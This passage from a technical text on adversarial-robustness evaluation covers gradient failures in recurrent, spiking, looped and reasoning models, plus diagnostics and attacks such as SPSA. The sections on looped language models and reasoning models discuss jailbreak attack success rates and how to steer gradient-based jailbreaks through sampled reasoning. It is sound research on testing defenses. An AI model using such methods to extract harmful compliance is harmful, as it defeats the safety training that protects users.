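Early work on adversarial examples mostly concerned image classifiers without recurrence. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) showed in *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* that an attacker can compute the derivatives needed to attack a recurrent network by unrolling it. Their main target was an LSTM that classified movie reviews as positive or negative.

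Because words are discrete, the attack replaced whole words instead of adding a small number to each one. The network represented every word in its 10,000-word dictionary as a list of 128 numbers. The attack computed the derivative of the prediction with respect to those numbers, which showed whether each should go up or down to change the prediction. It then replaced a word with the dictionary word whose numbers differed in the directions that best matched, and repeated this until the prediction changed. On 2,000 reviews averaging 71.06 words, the attack caused an error on every review by changing an average of 9.18 words. In one short negative review, replacing the first word with "Excellent" was enough to change the prediction.

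The experiment provides little evidence about long chains. The classifier averaged the LSTM's outputs over all the words, so every word could affect the prediction without passing through later state updates. The 2,000 reviews were also the training set, on which the network had 100% accuracy, compared with 78.21% on test reviews. In a second experiment, Papernot and colleagues altered the outputs of a simple recurrent network on ten-step sequences, but each output depended mainly on an input one or two steps earlier.

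### Exploding gradients in a speech denoiser

Recurrent layers are common in speech denoisers, which remove background noise from recordings. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, Schwarzer, Thomas and colleagues (2025) attacked four denoisers with a version of PGD. They limited the perturbation at each moment and frequency to a level that the speech should mask for human listeners, instead of using an $\ell_\infty$ budget. They then lowered this limit by 12 decibels.

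The attack minimized STOI, a measure of how intelligible the denoised speech is compared with the clean original. The table shows how much each model changed the STOI of an attacked recording. Without an attack, denoising raised STOI by about 0.04 on average. The main test covered several levels of noise and echo, with 20 speech samples for each, and used about an hour of computing time per attack on each model. The other test used a single setting and 5,000 iterations for every model.

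| Model | Main test | 5,000 iterations |
|---|---|---|
| Demucs | −1.08 | −1.08 |
| FRCRN | −0.99 | −1.03 |
| MP-SENet | −1.25 | −1.26 |
| Full-SubNet+ | −0.49 | −0.34 |

The attack reliably turned the output of the first three models into gibberish. Full-SubNet+ was much more resistant, which Schwarzer and colleagues attribute to obfuscated gradients. The norm of its input gradient often grew to $10^{30}$ or more during the attack, while the other models had norms in single digits. The attack capped the norm at 10, but the calculation remained numerically unstable. Because the norm grew during the attack, checking the gradient only at the unaltered recording could have missed the problem.

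The study does not identify the part of Full-SubNet+ that makes the gradient explode. The model combines attention, convolution and LSTMs, but the other three models also use recurrence, so recurrence alone cannot be the cause. The input format and the number of parameters did not explain the difference either. Recording the gradient's norm after each module would show where it increases sharply.

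It is also unclear how vulnerable Full-SubNet+ would be to a better attack. Perturbations made for the other models did not harm it, but this is weak evidence that it is robust, because perturbations did not transfer between any two of the four models. Schwarzer and colleagues did not try a gradient-free attack, though they suggest one might work better. Adding random noise to the attacked recordings gave all the models some protection, but the attack had not been adapted to this defense, for example by using EOT.

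### Surrogate derivatives in spiking networks

Neurons in a spiking network communicate through spikes, which are either 0 or 1. Each neuron has a membrane potential $v$ that accumulates its inputs and leaks away over time. When $v$ reaches a threshold $\theta$, the neuron fires and the potential resets. In a common version,

$$v_k = \lambda\, v_{k-1}(1 - s_{k-1}) + I_k, \qquad s_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v_k \ge \theta, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

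Here $I_k$ is the input at time step $k$, $s_k$ is the spike, and $\lambda$ is the share of the potential that remains after each step. The derivative of $s_k$ with respect to $v_k$ is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it does not exist. Training therefore uses BPDA, which replaces this derivative with a smooth surrogate in the backward pass.

The shape of the surrogate determines which neurons an attack can influence. If a neuron's potential $v$ is 0.6 below the threshold $\theta$, a rectangular surrogate that equals 1 within 0.5 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere gives it no gradient, although raising the potential by 0.6 would make it fire. The surrogate $1/(1+\pi^2(v-\theta)^2)$ gives the same neuron a slope of 0.22. Wide surrogates give more neurons a gradient, but that gradient can still be small, because slopes of 0.22 across ten layers multiply to about $3 \times 10^{-7}$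 before including the weights.

Increasing the number of time steps can raise or lower measured robustness. A longer run lengthens the chain through $v$, and with $\lambda = 0.5$ a gradient contribution that travels back ten steps shrinks to about a thousandth of its size. But a longer run also makes the network respond more like the smooth one that the surrogate describes, because a neuron's average firing rate can take only five values over four time steps but 101 values over 100. Networks with different numbers of steps are therefore hard to compare unless the tester tunes the attack separately for each.

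The surrogate does not affect the network's predictions, so a deployed model need not include it, and the attacker has to choose one. According to *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025), evaluations commonly reuse the surrogate from training, which can make an attack ineffective and the network look more robust than it is. The paper runs each attack separately with several surrogates and counts an input as broken if any succeeds. It also uses Square Attack, which needs no surrogate. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adapts the surrogate to the membrane potentials in the network under attack.

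Undefended spiking networks can be easy to attack despite the approximation. In *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2026), the accuracy of one such network fell to 5.92% under FGSM. The paper proposes a defense that moves membrane potentials away from the threshold and adds noise to the neurons. This defense reduced the number of neurons near the threshold by 40%. *MPD-SGR* (2025) similarly trains the network so that fewer potentials lie where the surrogate is nonzero.

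Both defenses could provide real robustness, because a small perturbation is less likely to flip a neuron that is far from its threshold. But a narrow surrogate gives no gradient for such a neuron, so moving neurons away from their thresholds also weakens the attack, even where harmful inputs remain. Attacking with wider surrogates would help separate the two effects. The 2026 paper presents a smoother loss surface and sparser gradients as evidence for its defense, but these would not help distinguish real robustness from a weakened attack.

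*Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) reports gradient sparsity of 29.01% to 37.88% in different parts of a spiking residual network, and suggests that this contributes to robustness by weakening gradient-based attacks. The paper rules out gradient masking because the gradient norms were stable. But a gradient with a stable norm may not point in a useful direction for an attack, so the sparsity could itself be a form of masking.

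### Looped language models

A looped language model passes its internal state through the same block of layers several times before it chooses each token (a word or part of a word). This adds computation without adding weights. The Ouro models run a block of 24 or 48 layers four times, for a total of 96 or 192 layers. Huginn, the model from *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), loops a block of only four layers, but it was trained with a random number of iterations that averaged 32. These chains of layers are about as long as those in very deep image classifiers, which PGD can usually attack.

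A bigger concern is that training may differentiate only the last few iterations to save memory. If an attack does the same, the part of the gradient it misses depends on how the prompt enters the loop. Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, distinguish carry loops, such as Ouro, from re-read loops, such as Huginn. In a carry loop, the prompt only sets the starting state, so the gradient at the prompt is exactly zero if the backward pass stops before reaching the first iteration.

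In a re-read loop, the model supplies the embedded prompt $e$ at every iteration, so the gradient is a sum over all $T$ of them:

$$\nabla_e L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} B_t^\top J_{t+1}^\top \cdots J_T^\top\, \nabla\ell(h_T).$$

Here $B_t$ is the Jacobian of iteration $t$ with respect to $e$. Truncation keeps only the last terms. Suppose an attack differentiates the last 8 of 32 iterations and the $B_t$ are all equal. The truncated sum contains 99.6% of the total in a direction where each iteration halves the gradient, but only 28% where each iteration multiplies it by 0.99. As with a truncated series in an equilibrium model, the error changes the gradient's direction as well as its size.

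Olszowiec and colleagues found that in the Ouro models and two of the three re-read models, between 76% and 89% of answer tokens had reached their final choice by the first iteration. An attack that differentiated only later iterations would skip the computation that determined those tokens. In Huginn, 33% of answer tokens had settled at the first iteration, and it took until iteration 8 to 11 of 16 for 90% to settle.

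They also added random noise to the state where it enters the loop. Noise four times as large as the state made the carry models produce broken or unrelated text, while noise fifty times as large left the re-read models mostly unaffected. The re-read models start from a random state anyway, and their loop receives an undamaged copy of the prompt at every iteration, so this result does not mean that they resist attacks on the prompt.

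In *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks could make Ouro models comply with harmful requests. They used a gradient-guided search, a genetic algorithm, and a method in which another language model rewrites the prompt. They also tested SafeBridge, their own safety training for looped models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded when the attack targeted the number of loops the model used, averaged over one to four loops. In the table, "fine-tuning" means ordinary supervised safety training.

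| Model | Gradient-guided | Genetic | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, original | 74.14% | 49.60% | 61.21% |
| Ouro-1.4B, SafeBridge | 6.98% | 6.53% | 4.58% |
| Ouro-2.6B, original | 81.82% | 51.62% | 85.65% |
| Ouro-2.6B, fine-tuned | 43.44% | 50.85% | 52.11% |
| Ouro-2.6B, SafeBridge | 11.99% | 10.75% | 9.72% |

The gradient-guided search was the strongest method on the original smaller model, so its gradients were evidently useful there. On the fine-tuned larger model, it did worse than both methods that use no gradients. That could be a sign of gradient masking, but the comparison is weak evidence because the three methods search different kinds of prompts.

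SafeBridge copies the state from the second loop and adds it to later loops. Its training code treats the copy as a constant, so an attack that reused this code would lose the gradient through the copy but keep the gradient through the ordinary loop. The low success of the two gradient-free methods suggests that the missing gradient would not explain most of SafeBridge's apparent robustness.

Combining attacks made for different numbers of loops had a larger effect. When Wang and colleagues counted a success if any of the four versions of the attack worked on a request, the gradient-guided search succeeded on 14.96% of requests to the smaller SafeBridge model and 26.34% to the larger one, more than twice the figures in the table. No published robustness evaluation of a looped language model appears to confirm that its attack gradients pass through every loop.

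### Reasoning in sampled text

Most reasoning models instead write out intermediate steps as text before answering. They sample each token from a probability distribution and pass only that token to the next step. A small change to the prompt shifts the probabilities but usually leaves the sampled tokens unchanged, so there is no ordinary derivative through the sampled text.

The probability of an answer still has a gradient. Let $x$ be the prompt in numerical form, $r$ the reasoning text and $y$ the answer the attacker wants. Averaging over all possible reasoning texts gives

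$$\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\bigl[\nabla_x\, p(y \mid x, r) + p(y \mid x, r)\,\nabla_x \log p(r \mid x)\bigr].$$

If an attacker samples one reasoning text and holds it fixed, backpropagation gives only the first term, the direct effect of the prompt on the answer, and misses the other term, the effect of the prompt on the reasoning. Suppose the model writes either text A or text B, and gives a harmful answer 90% of the time after A and 10% of the time after B. If the prompt affects only which text the model writes, the first term is zero, even though a prompt that always led to A could raise the harmful rate to 90%.

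The attacker can estimate the missing term by sampling many reasoning texts. But $\log p(r \mid x)$ is a sum over all the tokens in the text, so the estimate generally gets noisier as the reasoning gets longer. When the harmful answer is rare, most samples also contribute almost nothing to the estimate. Longer reasoning can therefore make a gradient-based attack less effective without making the model any safer.

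This bears on the claim that more reasoning improves robustness. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini more computing time to reason and found that the models resisted a variety of attacks better. In many cases, the attacks' success rate approached zero, though there were important exceptions. These results do not show how much of the lost success rate an attack would regain if it were optimized for its effect on the reasoning.

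*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. This is modest evidence that some of the added robustness is real, because it is not obvious why the benefit would depend on existing robustness if longer reasoning only obstructed the attacker's search.

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) found that longer reasoning also made smaller open models more robust, but consistently made them less robust when attackers could access the intermediate steps. One plausible reason is that a longer text has more places where harmful content can appear. If each of 1,000 steps independently had a 0.1% chance of containing harmful content, 63% of the texts would contain some. A safe final answer is not enough to protect against white-box attackers,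 because they can read every step.

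## Tests that reveal a failing attack

A tester can often tell that an attack is failing without knowing how robust the model is, because some results are impossible for an attack that works. For example, no classifier can resist an attacker who may replace the whole image, so if an attack with that freedom fails, the attack is faulty. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs of this kind, which a tester can check using only accuracy figures. Tests of the gradient itself take more work, but on a long computation they can show where the gradient first becomes unreliable.

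### One-step attacks that beat iterative ones

The tester runs FGSM and PGD on the same images with the same perturbation budget. PGD should fool the network at least as often as FGSM, as it did on Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network. If FGSM succeeds more often, PGD has probably got stuck.

Comparing PGD with FGSM can raise a false alarm when PGD's steps are too short. Ten steps of 0.5/255 change a color value by at most 5/255, while FGSM uses the full 8/255 in one step. The comparison can also miss a real problem. If the gradient is zero at the original image, both attacks return that image unchanged and score the same.

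### Black-box attacks that beat white-box ones

A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can, so a gradient-free or transfer attack should not beat a good gradient attack. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, describe a clear case where one does. They put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier, froze the classifier, and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one epoch (one pass through the data) at a very low learning rate. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a skip connection, which normally helps gradients flow.

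The table gives their results for a 152-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. The last column is for a defense that picks one of three such models at random for every query.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% | 95% |
| PGD, 50 steps | 92% | 94% |
| PGD with finite differences | 7% | 74% |
| Square Attack | 2% | 79% |
| PGD with BPDA | 0% | 6% |

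The finite-difference attack estimates the gradient by changing small groups of pixels and comparing the losses. Boytsov and colleagues also ran it on three adversarially trained networks without the denoiser, to check whether it was just a better attack than ordinary PGD. It was weaker on those networks, leaving accuracy between 53% and 65%, while PGD left between 42% and 53%. With the denoiser, it lowered accuracy more than PGD did, which is strong evidence of gradient masking.

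Randomness can hide this sign because a gradient-free attack compares the outputs of successive queries, and changing the model between queries disturbs the comparison. In another experiment, each of the three randomly chosen models contained a classifier adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255. AutoAttack's gradient attacks left 92.4% accuracy, and adding Square Attack lowered it only to 90.8%, a drop that a tester could easily have dismissed on its own. Adversarial examples made without the denoiser and transferred to the full defense left 18.2%.

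### Larger and unlimited budgets

Accuracy under attack should fall as the perturbation budget grows, and should reach 0% at a budget of 255/255, which allows any image. True accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because a larger budget allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

*Busting the Paper Ballot* reports results that violate both rules. Its networks decide whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot. The attack was AutoAttack's version of PGD, run on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles, once with a cross-entropy loss and once with a difference-of-logits loss. Some models were trained only on clearly filled or empty bubbles, and others also on artificial borderline marks.

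| Model | Borderline marks in training | Loss | 4/255 | 16/255 | 64/255 | 255/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | Yes | Cross-entropy | 16.8% | 64.7% | 64.5% | 64.4% |
| ResNet-20 | Yes | Logit difference | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-20 | No | Cross-entropy | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-20 | No | Logit difference | 100% | 99.5% | 50.0% | 0% |
| Twins (transformer) | Yes | Cross-entropy | 24.3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
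| Twins (transformer) | Yes | Logit difference | 1.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier | Yes | Cross-entropy | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Linear classifier | Yes | Logit difference | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0% | 0% |

At a perturbation budget of 255/255, five of the six convolutional networks in the study kept at least 45% accuracy when the attack used cross-entropy loss, but all six fell to 0% when it used the logit difference. For the ResNet-20 trained with borderline marks, accuracy under the cross-entropy attack rose from 16.8% to 64.7% as the budget grew, even though the logit-difference attack had already reduced it to 0% at the smallest budget.

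The linear classifier shows that a flat curve can be a false alarm. Its gradient points the same way at every input, so gradient masking cannot explain why accuracy stayed at 50% from 4/255 to 16/255. The attack had fooled the model on all the empty bubbles by 4/255, while the filled ones required a perturbation larger than 32/255. Plotting each class separately would show this difference.

Attack settings can also flatten the curve. Twenty steps of 1/255 cannot change a color value by more than 20/255, so raising the budget beyond that has no effect. The number of steps or their size has to grow with the budget.

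### Random samples that gradients miss

Athalye and colleagues suggest drawing 100,000 or more random points within the perturbation budget. If any of them fools the model on an image where the gradient attack failed, the gradient attack is too weak. This test works well on the one-dimensional logistic map, where ten draws usually beat PGD, but it rarely reveals a failing attack on images.

To see why, suppose the loss is linear and all 3,072 entries of a CIFAR-10 gradient have size $c$. With a budget of $\epsilon$, the best perturbation raises the loss by $3{,}072\,\epsilon c$. Uniform random draws change the loss by an amount with standard deviation

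$$\epsilon c\sqrt{3{,}072/3} = 32\,\epsilon c.$$

The best of 100,000 draws is typically about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean, or $141\,\epsilon c$, which is under 5% of what a good gradient achieves. Random sampling can therefore find no adversarial examples even when they are easy to reach in the right direction.

### Why passing all five is not enough

Athalye and colleagues warn that the five signs may miss some cases of masked gradients. Each sign compares one attack's result with another's, but every attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so the results can be consistent with one another and still all be too high.

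An attack can pass all these tests and still miss adversarial examples. Suppose perturbations of 4/255 and 10/255 would both fool a model, but PGD can find only the larger one because the smaller one acts through a rounding step with zero derivative. At a budget of 8/255, the model looks robust. PGD still does at least as well as FGSM and succeeds both at larger budgets and with no limit. Random sampling and Square Attack could easily miss the smaller perturbation too. The Twins model in the table passed both budget tests under cross-entropy, yet its measured accuracy at 4/255 was 23 points too high.

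### Gradient norms and exact zeros

For a long computation, the tester can record the size of the gradient after each step of the backward pass. A program that uses checkpointing already has these gradients. On a logarithmic plot, steady growth or shrinkage appears as a straight line, which suggests that repeating the loop is the cause. A sudden jump suggests a problem at one step. The tester should repeat the measurement during the attack, because some gradients explode only then, as in the speech denoiser Full-SubNet+.

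Gradient norms can be misleading when the scale of the states changes. If one step multiplies its state by 100 and the next divides it by 100, the gradient norm changes by a factor of 100 between them, but the attack is unaffected. Multiplying each gradient norm by the norm of the state at that step corrects for the change in scale.

Exact zeros should be counted separately because, although a few are normal, an entirely zero gradient makes the attack useless. The step at which the zeros first appear helps to identify the cause. *Busting the Paper Ballot* traces them to the softmax by comparing two similar-looking borderline marks. The logits were 49.2 and −48.6 for one mark and 18.5 and −18.1 for the other. Only the first saturated the softmax completely and gave a zero gradient. Because the loss caused the problem, a shorter or better-behaved network would not have helped. If the gradient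 is normal at the output but reaches zero partway through a loop, the loop is the likely cause.

Normal gradient sizes don't rule out masking. Boytsov and colleagues traced gradients through 50 steps of PGD on 500 images from each of three data sets, using the 152-layer network with and without the denoiser. They found no infinite or undefined values. In absolute value, only 10% to 30% of the entries were below 0.01, and 99% were below 2,000. The denoiser made the extreme values 10 to 100 times more extreme, but the researchers saw no apparent anomaly. Even so, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 92% under PGD and 0% under BPDA.

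### Finite differences along random directions

A finite-difference check compares the gradient $g$ with measured changes in the loss. The tester draws a random direction $v$ of length 1, chooses a small distance $h$, and checks whether

$$\frac{L(x+hv) - L(x-hv)}{2h} \approx g^\top v.$$

If the two sides differ for many directions, the backward pass is computing the wrong derivative. This test can expose inaccurate adjoint gradients, missing guidance terms and truncated loops. A randomized defense must use the same random draws for both losses and for the gradient.

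The check needs high precision. With a loss near 1 and $h = 0.0001$, rounding in 32-bit arithmetic can shift the left side by about 0.0006. If the gradient has length 0.01, the right side is typically only about 0.0002 for a CIFAR-10 image, because a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The tester should use 64-bit numbers and try several values of $h$.

Agreement at a tiny distance shows only that the gradient is correct. To see whether it is useful, the tester can take one real PGD step of size $\alpha$ and compare the change in loss with the predicted change:

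$$\rho = \frac{L(x+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(g)) - L(x)}{\alpha\,\|g\|_1}.$$

Here $\|g\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If $\rho$ is close to 1, the loss is nearly linear over the step. If $\rho$ is close to zero or negative, the loss does not change as the gradient predicts. For the first PGD step on the logistic map from 0.3, $\rho$ is −0.18. A low value late in an attack may only mean that the loss is near its maximum, so the tester should measure $\rho$ at the start.

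Neither check helps when the function is flat. A rounding operation has a zero gradient, and the measured change is also zero for small $h$. The gradient and the measurement therefore agree, even though a slightly larger change to the input could alter the output.

### Neighboring gradients and shorter loops

The tester can also compute the gradients at two inputs one PGD step apart and measure their cosine similarity. A value near 1 means successive steps will move the input in nearly the same direction. For unrelated gradients of a CIFAR-10 image, the value is usually within a few hundredths of zero. No fixed threshold separates reliable gradients from unreliable ones, so the same measurement on an undefended classifier is a useful control. For a randomized defense, the tester should first compare two gradients at the same input, because noise alone can lower the similarity.

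A high cosine similarity between gradients can be misleading if one direction dominates the product of Jacobians, because the gradients can then point in similar directions even if following them does little to improve the attack.

Changing the number of steps in the loop tests the effect of depth more directly. If accuracy under attack rises with the number of steps, the gradient may be failing. But changing the number of steps also changes the model. Defense-GAN, for example, made more errors on unaltered digits when its loop was shorter.

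A better test keeps all the steps in the forward pass and shortens only the backward pass. For example, the tester can differentiate only the last 20 steps and treat the earlier ones as the identity. If this cruder gradient makes the attack stronger, the full gradient was poor. The full gradient may still be poor even if the attack gets weaker, because the identity can be a bad substitute for the earlier steps, as it was for diffusion purification. The tester can also make adversarial examples on a version of the model with few steps and try them on the full model.

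### An example log

In this example with invented numbers, a defense passes each CIFAR-10 image through a 200-step loop before classifying it. A PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 8/255 and a step size of 2/255 leaves accuracy at 71%.

| Measurement | Value |
|---|---|
| Gradient norm at the output of the loop | 0.4 |
| After going back 50 steps | 4.6 |
| After going back 100 steps | 53 |
| After going back 150 steps | 600 |
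| At the input | 6,900 |
| Zero, infinite or undefined entries | None |
| Finite-difference slope divided by predicted slope, small $h$, 64-bit | 1.00 |
| Predicted rise in loss over one PGD step | 2,400 |
| Measured rise in loss over that step | 0.3 |
| Cosine between gradients one step apart | 0.01 |
| Accuracy when PGD differentiates only the last 20 steps | 24% |

The norm grows about 11.5-fold every 50 steps, or 5% per step, so the whole loop contributes to the growth. The values are still far below the limit of 32-bit arithmetic. The finite-difference ratio of 1.00 shows that the backward pass is correct, so there is no need to look for a programming error.

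The loss rises by 0.3 instead of the predicted 2,400, and one step later the gradient points in an unrelated direction. The gradient is correct, but it is almost useless for predicting the effect of a change of 2/255. Attacking with the shorter backward pass confirms this, since it lowers accuracy from 71% to 24%. The tester should discard the 71% and treat the 24% as only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

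### Automatic indicators

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) note in *Indicators of Attack Failure* that 13 defenses published after evaluation guidelines appeared still had overestimated robustness. They therefore defined six indicators of common failures, each of which a program can check.

| Indicator | Condition that triggers it |
|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is entirely zero, or computing it causes an error |
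| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points within 0.001 of the input, the loss differs by an average of 10% or more |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later image that is not one |
| Incomplete optimization | At least 1% of the total improvement in the loss came in the last 10 iterations |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools the substitute model used for gradients but not the real defense |
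| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation budget |

The tester computes the first two indicators on about ten images and fixes any problem before attacking the full set. After the attack, they check for silent success, incomplete optimization and transfer failure. If the attack still fails without explanation, they run it on a few images with no limit on the size of the perturbation.

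Pintor and colleagues applied this procedure to seven defenses, using 100 images for each. The middle columns show results for AutoAttack's two versions of PGD without any adjustment to the defense.

| Defense | Original attack | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, logit ratio | After fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All (keeps only the largest activations) | 67% | 35% | 28% | 9% |
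| Random input transformations | 32% | 12% | 12% | 0% |
| Ensemble trained for diversity | 48% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength (detector) | 77% | 3% | 68% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | 74% | 51% | 70% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection (detector) | 75% | 2% | 20% | 3% |

At least one indicator was active in every original evaluation. Some fixes were simple, such as increasing the attack on the ensemble from 10 steps to 100, which lowered accuracy from 48% to 0%. Silent success affected 23% of images for k-Winners-Take-All and 33% for random transformations. It was caused by an error in PGD, which returned its last image instead of its best one. Pintor and colleagues found the same error in four widely used attack libraries. No indicator was active for their two controls, an undefended network and an adversarially trained one.

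Pintor and colleagues also examined six published robust models with AutoAttack's PGD and judged all six evaluations unreliable because of unconstrained failure. The indicator was active on all ten test images for one model and on two to five of ten for the others. This is weaker evidence than the results in the table, because an attack without a perturbation limit moves far from the original image, and getting stuck there does not prove that the limited attack misses adversarial examples within 8/255. Pintor and colleagues did not demonstrate a stronger attack on these six models.

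The indicators also have gaps that matter for long computations. A wrong but nonzero gradient, such as one from an inaccurate adjoint solution, does not count as unavailable and may not trigger any other indicator, except perhaps unconstrained failure. The published pseudocode checks for a norm of zero or a software error, so an overflow that produces undefined numbers without raising an error could also go undetected. Finite-difference checks and a test for undefined values would fill these gaps. Pintor and colleagues warn that a stronger attack might succeed even when no indicator is active.

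### Planted adversarial examples

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, test an attack on a modified model in which they know that adversarial examples exist. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw random points well inside the perturbation budget and others exactly at its limit.
2. Run all the points through the defended model and record the features just before its last layer.
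3. Replace the last layer with a new linear one that separates the inner points, including the original image, from those at the limit.
4. Run the original attack on the modified model, starting from the original image.

If the new layer separates the points perfectly, every point at the limit is an adversarial example for the original image. An attack passes if it finds an adversarial example for at least 95% of the images. The tester scales the new layer's weights so that the logits keep their original range, which preserves problems such as a saturated softmax. The tester also tries about as many random points as the attack made queries. If random points do nearly as well, the test is too easy to show anything about the attack.

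Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to 13 published defenses for which stronger attacks than the originals were available. The original attacks failed the test for 11 of them. One of these defenses, by Sarkar and colleagues, had no known break at the time. Its original attack scored only 4%, which led Zimmermann and colleagues to find that batch normalization was still updating its statistics during the attack. After they fixed this and increased PGD from 20 to 75 steps, the attack scored 100%, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to at most 1%.

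Defenses that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. In the first, the planted examples must avoid detection. In the second, the attack must find examples that the detector flags, which exposes attacks that ignore the detector. One such attack scored 26% on the first version and 63% on the second. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 99% and lowered robust accuracy from 99% to under 12%.

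The two flawed evaluations passed the test for different reasons. In the first, the attack tried to move images away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct one, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test could not reveal this error because the modified model makes no mistakes on the original images. In the second, random points succeeded more than 75% of the time, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder.

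The tester can adjust the test's difficulty when setting up the new layer. Adding planted points makes the test easier. Adding inner points makes it harder, as does moving the decision boundary closer to the planted points, which leaves the attack less room to succeed. On one defense, moving the boundary closer lowered the scores of two weak versions of PGD, while the FAB attack kept a perfect score. FAB had also reduced the real defense's accuracy to 0.71%, compared with 32.32% and 8.16% for the two versions of PGD.

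Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version of the test and making it easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. This favors the attack, because the tester stops as soon as the attack passes. How far the attack outperforms random sampling is therefore more informative than whether it passes.

The test suits long computations because it changes only the last layer, so if the model starts with a purification loop, the attack still has to send its gradient through that loop. But a loop that removes random perturbations almost completely will give nearly identical features for the inner and planted points. If the new layer cannot separate them, the tester has to skip the image. If the loop is randomized, a planted point may be adversarial under one set of random draws and not under the next. The tester would then have to confirm that the planted points still fool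 the modified model over many draws before concluding that the attack was at fault for missing them.

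## Building and reporting an evaluation that can be trusted

When a test shows that an attack is failing, the tester has to find what is wrong with the gradient before choosing a better attack, because a fix for one fault may not work for another. Readers also need to know how thorough the search was to judge the resulting score.

### Matching the remedy to the fault

| Gradient | Remedy | Cost | When it fails |
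|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Recompute it exactly, with checkpointing if memory is short | One extra forward pass per gradient | A step has no useful derivative |
| Noisy | Average over more random draws | Four times the draws to halve the error | The loop amplifies the noise, or different draws need different perturbations |
| Correct but uninformative | Change the loss or the step size | Almost none | The loop itself makes the direction useless |
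| Correct but uninformative | Differentiate a shorter stand-in for the loop | Usually less than the full gradient | The stand-in behaves differently from the real loop |
| Correct but uninformative | Search without gradients | Thousands to millions of forward passes | The input has many values, or the outputs are random or flat |

A backward pass takes roughly twice as long as a forward pass, and checkpointing repeats the forward pass, so one exact gradient takes about as long as four forward passes. PGD with 100 iterations and 20 random draws per iteration requires 2,000 gradients per image, or about 8,000 forward passes' worth of compute. If one step of the computation has no useful derivative, the tester can use BPDA for that step and keep exact derivatives for the rest.

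When the gradient is correct but uninformative, changing the step size is the easiest thing to try. The PGD in AutoAttack does this automatically. Croce and Hein set the first step to twice the perturbation budget. At set points, the attack halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then returns to the best image so far. With a budget of 8/255 and 100 iterations, the step can shrink from 16/255 to 0.125/255 by iteration 93. That is short enough for the logistic map after eight applications, but each further application halves the distance between peaks, so even the smallest step soon becomes too long.

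### SPSA

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is an optimization method from 1992 that Uesato and colleagues turned into an attack. It draws a random pattern $v_i$ whose $D$ entries are each $+1$ or $-1$, one for every input value, and compares the loss on either side of the current image:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{L(x+\delta v_i) - L(x-\delta v_i)}{2\delta}\,v_i.$$

The attack averages $n$ such estimates, takes a step and projects the result back into the budget. Because $\delta$ is a finite distance, the estimate can miss oscillations much narrower than $\delta$. The estimate is zero wherever the loss is flat over that distance, so gradient masking can defeat this kind of attack too.

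The price is noise. If the loss is linear with gradient $g$, entry $j$ of one estimate is

$$g_j + \sum_{k\neq j} g_k\,v_k v_j.$$

The sum averages to zero, but every other input value contributes to it. If all the entries of $g$ have size $c$, the average of $n$ estimates has a standard deviation of $c\sqrt{(D-1)/n}$. For a CIFAR-10 image, 100 patterns give the correct sign for about 57% of the entries, barely better than guessing, and 8,192 patterns give it for about 95%. For a 224 × 224 pixel photograph, which has 150,528 values, 8,192 patterns give the correct sign for only 59%.

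Uesato and colleagues measured the effect on an undefended ImageNet classifier with 75% clean accuracy. With perturbations of up to 2/255 and at most 300 iterations, SPSA reduced accuracy to 29% using 256 patterns per iteration, 2% using 2,048, and 0% using 8,192. Testing with only 256 patterns would therefore have overstated the network's robustness.

Uesato and colleagues used 8,192 patterns and at most 100 iterations in their main experiments. The formula gives up to 1.6 million runs of the model per image, although many attacks finished in under ten iterations. Running all 100 iterations would take more than five days per image at the original PixelDefend's speed of 3.6 images per second. Because of the computation required, they tested their version of PixelDefend on only 100 images.

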